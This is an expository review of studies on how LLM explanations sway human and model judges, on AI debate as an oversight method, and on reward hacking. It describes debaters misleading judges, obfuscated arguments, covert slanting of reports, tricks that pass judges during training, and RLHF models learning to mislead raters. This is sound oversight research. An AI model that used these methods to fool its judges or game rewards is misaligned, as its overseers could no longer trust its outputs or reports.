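In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas above to the published percentages.

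| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues' results suggest that all four kinds of explanation improved discrimination somewhat, and that the full chain of thought did so at least as much as the two-sided explanation. This is milder than their own conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really improved discrimination and that the others were persuasive without being informative. The explanations differed more clearly in *c*. One-sided arguments and full chains of thought made people more willing to accept answers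 in general, while two-sided explanations and summaries hardly did. Even this is tentative, because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, and a seven-point gap, such as that between 54.2% and 46.9%, could easily be due to chance.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much they had learned. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes most often for the one-sided arguments (83%), which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards, and least often for R1's actual chain of thought (56.5%). When people found the chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. "Helpful" seems to have meant little more than "convincing", which should concern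 developers who train models on such ratings.

A more persuasive style does not necessarily persuade people more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose hypotheses were registered in advance. Each of 320 people made 20 predictions about either whether somebody earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Three quarters also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

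Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the model and reduce accuracy. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the most persuasive style did not increase reliance further and may have put some people off. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This is roughly the pattern in the last row of the invented example, where accuracy holds steady while more errors get through. It appeared even though participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which raters seldom do in ordinary use.

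### Flaws that readers miss

A rater who can't check the answer may still notice errors in the reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this by planting errors in chains of thought about 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text. Each of 800 people read one chain of thought and its verdict, then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

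When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% of readers reported an error, and 66% did when it invented a detail. Only 39% did when it left out a necessary step, and 16% reported an error when there was none. Missing steps matter here because an argument that fits either conclusion usually leaves one out. Park and colleagues suggest that readers supply the missing premise themselves, assuming it was too obvious to mention. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning the researchers had not altered. GPT-5.2, which classified the flaws, found them in roughly 56% to 68% of chains of thought from six models.

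People who overlooked an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read flawless reasoning (3.12 against 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who reported the error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error. They may have read less critically because they liked the conclusion, or noticing an error may have made others less likely to agree with it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

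The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". Readers reported errors 50% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident, though their agreement and trust hardly changed. These figures appear to include the flawless chains of thought, because they average about 46%, whereas readers reported errors in 58% of the flawed ones. Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues report that tone made the most difference for missing steps, so confident wording probably also led readers to miss real errors.

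Layout can matter as much as wording. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 set out its reasoning in six formats, planted errors in some of them, and asked 50 people to find the faulty step. They measured something close to "utility", which Sun (2026) uses in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* to mean whether an explanation helps the user achieve a goal such as an accurate decision.

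The most popular format was a plan followed by its execution, preferred by 26% of people. With it, people found 57% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 19% of the correct solutions. Only 22% preferred an ordinary step-by-step chain of thought, but with it people found 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 8% of the correct solutions. A third format, which divided the problem into smaller ones, got the most votes for helping people evaluate answers critically. People did find 90.5% of the errors with it, but they also raised false alarms at the highest rate, 21%.

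Judging from the percentages, only about 25 people saw a correct solution in each format, so the differences in false alarms amount to two or three people. The difference between 57% and 95.5% is too large for so few people to explain. Lim and colleagues do not establish why the plan made errors harder to find, but a sensible plan may have reassured people that the solution was sensible too.

### Model judges

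Developers often use models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read text and images. Each judge saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. There were 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, and 96 of the proposed answers were wrong. For each answer, the researchers varied only the explanation, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote.

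| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Chain of thought | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |

On average, the explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers but barely changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion *c* fell by between 0.39 and 0.45, while *d′* rose by less than 0.1, which could be chance. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that the judges were accepting many more wrong answers. When shown an explanation, the judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

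Adding rhetoric to a plain explanation made it no more persuasive to model judges, as was the case with human readers. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats, flattery and appeals to experts. How rhetorical a technique sounded did not correlate with how many wrong answers it led the judges to accept.

The content of the explanation did matter. In one control condition, Cai and colleagues used empty text about carefully examining the image and considering "all relevant factors", which made the judges very slightly stricter. In another, they attached a rationale written for a different question in the same field, so a judge assessing an answer about national income might read about disease in Tajikistan. All 14 judges became stricter, *c* rose by 0.95, and the share of right answers they rejected rose 31 points to 54%.

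The judges evidently checked whether the explanation supported the answer, since neither its presence nor its subject area was enough to persuade them. But they did too little to check it against the picture. The mismatched explanations also show that an irrelevant explanation can lead judges to reject a correct answer. In ordinary use, one might indicate a problem with the model. Here the researchers had shuffled the explanations, so a mismatch had no bearing on whether the answer was right.

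The effect varied widely between judges. The eight open-weight models accepted wrong answers about 20 percentage points more often when they had an explanation. Four of the six closed models accepted them 4 to 13 points more often, and the other two less often. One of those two, GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted 72% of wrong answers without an explanation and 61.5% with a plain justification. It also accepted more right answers, so the explanations helped it tell right answers from wrong ones. But on a separate set of pictures, explanations made Luna more likely to accept wrong answers. The researchers ran the closed models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, and these models might be harder to mislead if they reasoned for longer.

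Persuasive arguments swayed the judges even on questions they could usually answer themselves. The judges answered a set of 70 easy questions correctly 93% of the time when asked directly, but persuasive arguments raised their acceptance of wrong answers to those questions from 16% to 23%. Telling the judges to be conservative, or to work out their own answer first, helped on average but not reliably. The instruction to be conservative raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 23 percentage points and lowered another's by one.

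### When explanations help

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking, found no sign that explanations increased reliance on wrong verdicts. The 208 participants decided whether to use a model's verdict on a claim or do more research. Each person saw eight claims, and the model was wrong about half of them. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage.

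Both kinds of explanation included quotes from the documents and described how each one related to the claim. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy that went into building it. The model judged this false, and its explanation was that the claim came from a misleadingly shortened quotation. The full quotation made this claim only about badly sited windmills and added that a well-placed one could generate that much energy within three years.

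People who read explanations of the verdict used 76% of the model's correct verdicts and 39% of its wrong ones. The figures were 71% and 32% for people who read explanations of uncertainty, and 73% and 36% for people who read no explanation. None of the differences was statistically significant, and *d′*, which measures how well people told correct verdicts from wrong ones, was about 1 in every group. People rated the explanations as helpful, but the explanations had no measurable effect on this ability.

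Warren and colleagues think that quoting the evidence makes it easier for people to notice when an explanation misreads it. Almost two thirds of their participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show that access to them prevented over-reliance. The explanations may even have discouraged checking, since people who were given one opened all the documents less often than people who weren't (about 56% against 83%). With longer documents, people might have relied on the quotations alone, and a model could choose quotations that favoured its verdict.

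Pointing to evidence can also lead judges to accept more wrong answers. In another of their experiments, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around whichever object the proposed answer named. Judges accepted 27% of wrong answers without an explanation, 42.5% with one, and 50% with an explanation and a box. The boxed object really was there, but the model could have drawn an equally accurate box for a wrong answer. The full quotation about windmills is more useful because it would have read differently if the claim had been true. An explanation helps raters tell right answers from wrong ones when it directs them to something that depends on whether the answer is right, and when they look at it.

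The evidence on two-sided explanations is mixed. They seemed to help people with exam problems that most of them could not solve, but on common-sense questions, reading both arguments narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. Prior knowledge may explain the difference. In the exam study, people who said they knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly with no explanation and only 61.5% with arguments on both sides, though few people said they knew. A good argument against the right answer is little use to someone who already knows it, and may change their mind. In both studies a single model wrote both arguments, whereas in debate each side has an advocate trying to win.

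Raters may also do better if they know which flaws to look for. Park and colleagues gave models their examples of flawed reasoning and varied the instructions. The models detected 31% of missing steps when asked generally to find errors and 79% when given a list of possible kinds of error. They wrongly reported errors in 20% of the flawless reasoning in both cases, so *d′* rose from 0.3 to 1.6. Instructions that specifically targeted missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the models then reported errors in half of the flawless reasoning, and *d′* fell to 1.3.

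## Debate between models arguing opposite sides

Raters might also notice more flaws if an opponent had a reason to point them out. Irving and colleagues designed debate around this idea. They hoped that even if an argument for a false answer looked good on its own, it would do worse once an equally able opponent attacked it.

### How a debate works

The simplest version has five rules:

1. Two models see the same question.
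2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most true and useful things.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. A judge who stopped reading there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which would lead the judge to choose Alaska. The second then points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses,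 because it has conceded that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

The full case for an answer includes every consideration, every reply to it and every reply to the reply, which is far too much for a judge to read. A debate follows only one line of argument and reply. If both debaters are strong, each steers towards the weakest point in the other's case, so the result is evidence about the whole case. Similarly, an amateur Go player can learn which of two professionals is better by watching them play, without being able to evaluate their moves.

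Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a billion and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves that add up to it. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in two, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. In theory, debate between perfect players lets a judge who can do only quick calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.

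Debate relies on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because the opponent needs to find only one flaw in a case that the liar has to defend in full. The judge must then treat a single exposed flaw as decisive, even if the liar's other points sounded good. That is reasonable for a proof, which needs all its steps, but not for a case built from many weak pieces of evidence. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

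"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the pictures. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit beforehand. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the dishonest one could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show.

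In the original proposal, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Most experimenters instead assign the sides so that one debater defends the false answer. Each answer then has a defender whether or not it is true, so the judge has to decide from the arguments alone.

### How much of an advantage the true side needs

A simple model shows what the judge is up against. Suppose that each side's performance varies from one debate to the next, with a standard deviation of *s*. Let *d* be the true side's average advantage from being right, and *b* any advantage it gets from rhetoric, which is negative if the false side has the better rhetoric. If the judge picks whichever side performs better, then

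P(true side wins) = Φ((*d* + *b*) / (√2·*s*))

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into the share of the curve below it. The √2 appears because both performances vary. The last column gives the chance that the true side wins at least two of three independent debates.

| Advantage from being right (*d*) | Advantage from rhetoric (*b*) | True side wins | Wins a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
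| 0.5*s* | 0 | 64% | 70% |
| 0.5*s* | −0.5*s* | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5*s* | −1.0*s* | 36% | 30% |
| 2.0*s* | 0 | 92% | 98% |
| 2.0*s* | −0.5*s* | 86% | 94% |

Repeating a debate reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of rhetoric. When rhetoric outweighs the advantage of being right, repetition makes the judge wrong more often. The true side also loses more to the same rhetorical advantage when *d* is small. It loses 14 percentage points in the second row and about 6 in the last.

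The size of *d* depends on the question, the debaters and the judge, and the model doesn't specify it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives a debate about a system of equations as an easy case, because anyone can see who won, and a debate about which of two immigration policies to choose as a harder one. Only experiments can show how large the advantage is with real judges.

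### Debates with human judges

The early experiments mostly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one debater argues for an assigned answer. Debate helped mainly when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had debaters argue about such a text and quote from it, and found that judges with limited access to it could work out the truth. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Khan and colleagues (2024) also found gains with a hidden text, but debate's advantage weakened when the judge could read the text too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. Some of the early benefit therefore probably came from debaters finding useful quotations, which doesn't help a judge who has all the facts but can't see what follows from them.

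Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. People chose a statement, read Claude Opus 4.5 arguing for both sides or questioned it as a consultant for one, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas in consultancy it slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages also show who changed their minds:

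| | Started right and switched | Started wrong and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

The consultant changed more minds than debate did, but it was about as likely to talk people out of the right answer as out of the wrong one. It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Debate mostly changed minds toward the right answer, and raised average confidence from 58 to 68.

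The debate group's improvement is weak evidence that debate helps, because the group started below 50% and would have improved even if they had tossed a coin after reading. Their final score, 53 right out of 92, is not clearly better than coin-tossing. The table is stronger evidence, because people who tossed coins would have abandoned right and wrong answers at the same rate.

The true side may also have had an unusually easy task. Carro and colleagues made each debater argue from a general belief about the technology to keep the two from converging, but the false side's belief was sometimes absurd. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, one debater said that the ban on supersonic passenger flights had kept Concorde off profitable routes. Its opponent had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally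 exist." The argument is logical, but anyone who has heard of Concorde knows that its premise is false.

The consultant was a weak baseline because it argued for the false statement about as often as the true one. A judge who always believed it would have been right about half the time. In ordinary use, a model usually argues for the answer it has chosen, so a judge might do well simply to agree with a model that knows the subject.

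Judges who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. In a larger group that had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. Combining judges helped less than one might expect. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, 62.5% of the groups were right. A majority vote can correct one judge's mistake, but an unusually good argument for the false side can mislead all three judges because they read the same debate. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 63% before a post-debate discussion and 62% after it.

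In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rhetoric directly. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one model accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways, by exploiting first impressions, adding logical fallacies, adding jargon or making them longer. They rewrote the truthful side in half of the rewritten debates and the false side in the rest. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

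The changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant, so it's unclear from this experiment which of them work. In the model above, *b* must be about 0.3*s* to shift an even contest by 8.6 points. If *d* were 0.5*s*, rhetoric of that strength on the false side would cut the true side's chance of winning from 64% to 55%.

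Six models also judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point figure therefore overstates the effect of such techniques when nobody has tested them first. It may be a better guide to debaters trained against a judge, since that training also selects for techniques that win.

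Speaking order had a larger apparent effect than rhetoric. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. Overall, people seem to have been right only about half the time, so either the truthful side had almost no advantage in these debates or something else cancelled it. The innocent suspects were hard to dismiss because the researchers had picked the ones that readers of the stories suspected most.

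After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. The 88 people who correctly identified the rewritten side had chosen it 48% of the time, while the others had chosen it 63% of the time. Recognising the rhetoric may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased. Among participants who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is a correlation, so directing other people to the physical evidence might not help them.

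### Debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to eight model judges and got mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models' training data probably included most of the facts already, so the debates could add little new information.

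To create judges who were wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief. Claude judges with a false belief were right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under the same instruction rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are little evidence of how models handle their own mistakes, because the instructions told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that never changed its view may just have been playing the assigned role.

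*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a better idea of when a model judge benefits from debate. A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defends its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages their performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

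| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

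The last two columns show how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had worked through the solution itself. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after the critic had spoken, often just summarising what the two sides had said.

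The experiment covered only five pairs, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it can't show whether either would be enough alone. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable. The gain depended partly on the prompt, since a simpler one halved the Qwen3.5-122B gain to 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. One-sided explanations made many of the image judges approve wrong solutions more often. The gain from debate came almost entirely from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique may therefore help judges tell right answers from wrong ones as well as a full debate does, while using less compute.

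This critic was free to agree, so the fact that it objected was informative, which is not true of an opponent assigned to object. In the successful pairs, the judges scored within three points of the critic. They could have done this by copying its verdict without following its argument, but the high rates of checking suggest that they did more than copy. Still, part of debate's benefit here comes from knowing which side a capable model chose, and assigning sides removes that information.

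### Flaws that neither side can find

Although a critic who sees that a solution fails can usually point to the failure, a debater may be sure that an argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with an example from Barnes (2020).

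A dishonest debater might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two primes, each a thousand digits long. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so they know that at least one claim about the ranges is false. To find a false one, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If the honest debater guesses the wrong range, its opponent divides that range further and keeps making true claims about the pieces until the judge checks one, finds it correct, and accepts the false answer.

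The problem also occurs outside number theory. Barnes saw it in debates between people on physics questions. The original theory missed it by assuming extremely powerful debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this theory required the honest debater to be able to simulate a computation for exponentially many steps. They avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, but this gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of it.

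Prover-estimator debate keeps that advantage by changing what the opponent has to do:

1. A prover gives its answer, and an estimator states how probable it thinks that answer is.
2. The prover breaks the answer into smaller claims that are supposed to establish it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to those claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn.
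5. At the last level, human judgment settles a single small claim.

At each level, when the prover correctly identifies whether one of the estimator's probabilities is too high or too low, it gains in proportion to the error and the estimator loses the same amount. In the example of the large number, the estimator runs the quick test and assigns "this number is prime" a probability of zero. It can then assign each range an equal probability of being the one that contains the smallest factor. These probabilities are consistent with each other, and the prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't reliably identify which of them is wrong. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, only to assign probabilities that accurately reflect its uncertainty.

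Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this protocol, an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's expected winnings low. The amount of computation the estimator needs depends on how much the prover uses, not on how hard the flaw is to find. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the correct answer to every claim in its breakdown and the breakdown is stable. Stability means that if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

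Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a quarter of those studies, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error at each step could then ruin the conclusion, if the errors never occurred together. The estimator can defeat such an argument by expressing a little doubt about every step, even if every step is right.

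The protocol can't distinguish correct but unstable arguments from incorrect ones, so it rejects some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. They also think people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. Moral arguments about nearly balanced dilemmas often have this problem, since a small change in the weight given to one consideration can reverse the verdict.

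The guarantee also weakens as arguments get deeper. An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is now the number of levels in the breakdown. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 1/4,100. The estimator's errors have to be smaller than this for the reward to be meaningful. The computation it needs grows with the square of the required precision, which multiplies it by about 17 million in this example. An earlier version of the paper also had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

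### Correct verdicts with slanted reasons

Even if a protocol guaranteed correct verdicts, debaters could still choose which true reasons to give. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could win honestly while choosing evidence that also suggests somebody neglected the maintenance. The judge would reach the right verdict on the bridge, but would also form a belief about who was to blame that nobody had argued for or challenged.

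In one formal version of debate, a debater can provably give the judge information about a fact it knows that the debate is not about. The debater reports the probability of each step in a long computation, and its opponent can challenge any report that is off by more than a set tolerance. The debater raises every report slightly if the fact is true and lowers every report slightly if it is false. If the shift stays well within the tolerance, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But over *T* reports, each shifted by Δ, the information that the judge could extract about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until little remains to be revealed. A debater that halved the shift could convey as much with four times as many reports.

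Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent challenge the average of the last *N* reports as well as individual ones. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant shift, so the tolerance can shrink in proportion to √*N*. This gives the judge more to check and works only against a consistent shift. The result is a theorem about numerical reports, and nobody has measured how far a debater could slant a judge's beliefs this way in ordinary language.

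Slanted arguments in a debate can mislead judges who also use the transcript to learn about the subject, and anyone who later uses it as a record of why the verdict was right. They do no harm to judges who use the debate only to settle its question.

### Questions without an answer key

A judge may also start with an opinion on the question. Irving and colleagues worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. A debate follows only one line of argument, which may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

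Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, using human judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Carro and colleagues, who used a similar design, report that debate improved those judges' accuracy, but by less than in their own experiment. This might be because people probably hold views on COVID-19 and the climate more firmly than views on exascale computing. But Rahman and colleagues' judges also started out more accurate, so they had less room to improve.

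These claims are controversial but have right answers, so researchers can measure whether judges moved towards them. Researchers can't do this for most moral dilemmas. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 questions that lack a right answer to measure against, mostly moral dilemmas and some about contentious opinions. They asked each of four models every question several times, in different wordings, and took a stable answer as the model's belief. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

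All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. But another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, and it rated those that went against a debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments.

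Another explanation is that the judge already shared many of the debaters' views. Leading models tend to give similar moral verdicts for similar reasons, so a debater arguing for its own belief would often be defending a view the judge already held, and could win with the weaker argument. The results fit this explanation. In one format, the judge assessed each question 24 times, with different debaters on each side and the arguments in both orders, and on average it chose the same answer 84.5% of the time. Some of that consistency is reasonable, because the questions included dilemmas with a fairly obvious answer. But if the judge usually keeps its answer whoever is arguing, a win reflects the judge's existing views more than the quality of the arguments.

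Speaking order mattered too. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. In the detective stories, however, people seemed to favour the first.

Letting debaters choose their own side did not make them stick to their beliefs. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's belief, such as a vindictive judge for a model that put duty before retribution. The models often switched to the side this judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that free choice would lead both debaters to the truth, but it can also lead both to argue for whatever the judge wants to hear, with nobody arguing against it.

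Irving and colleagues proposed an experiment that might show whether debate helps with moral questions. Researchers would pick a subject on which people's unaided answers are known to be biased, then see whether the bias shrinks as the debate goes from one step to two or three. They wouldn't need an agreed answer to each dilemma, but they would need to agree on what counts as bias in order to show that a debate improved people's judgment and didn't just change their minds.

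Some questions may be too close to call. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who says so and defends it successfully, but Carro and colleagues made the judge choose a side even when the dilemma was nearly balanced. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities, so a judge who learned nothing from a debate could stay near 50%.

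## Training models on judged reasons

Most of the debaters in these experiments were ordinary models following instructions, with no training in persuading the judge. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and developers already train models on judged answers and explanations. The model writes many answers with reasons, a judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write text like the high-scoring answers. The adjusted model then writes the next batch.

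This repetition can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a training signal without doing what the designers wanted the signal to measure. This can happen even if the judge is fairly good initially.

### How a good judge loses its value

Suppose that half of a model's answers to maths questions are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of those. Nearly all of the rest contain ordinary mistakes, and the judge accepts 30% of them. But one answer in 10,000 is wrong and contains a trick that gets past the judge 99% of the time. In a simple version of training, each round changes the share of each kind of answer like this:

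new share = old share × (acceptance rate for that kind / acceptance rate overall)

| Rounds of training | Answers that are correct | Answers the judge accepts | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 30 | 89% | 82% | 0.8 |
| 40 | 50% | 90% | 0.8 |
| 50 | 11% | 97% | 0.8 |

Training first removes the ordinary mistakes, and accuracy rises sharply. Almost all the remaining wrong answers then contain the trick, which gives them a small advantage with the judge, so the judge's acceptance becomes weak evidence that an answer is wrong. With further training, the trick's advantage compounds until most answers contain it. The judge applies the same standards throughout, and its scores never fall. A developer who knew the right answers could stop training at round ten, but would have little need for the judge.

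Using a judge to choose the best of ten drafts also makes the judge's verdict less informative, but training has a larger effect because it can make behaviour common that the model almost never showed before. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which slows this process.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on people. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train the main model to get high scores from it. One 7-billion-parameter model in the study read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another of the same size wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned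 more for correct judgments.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Mistaken judgments, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

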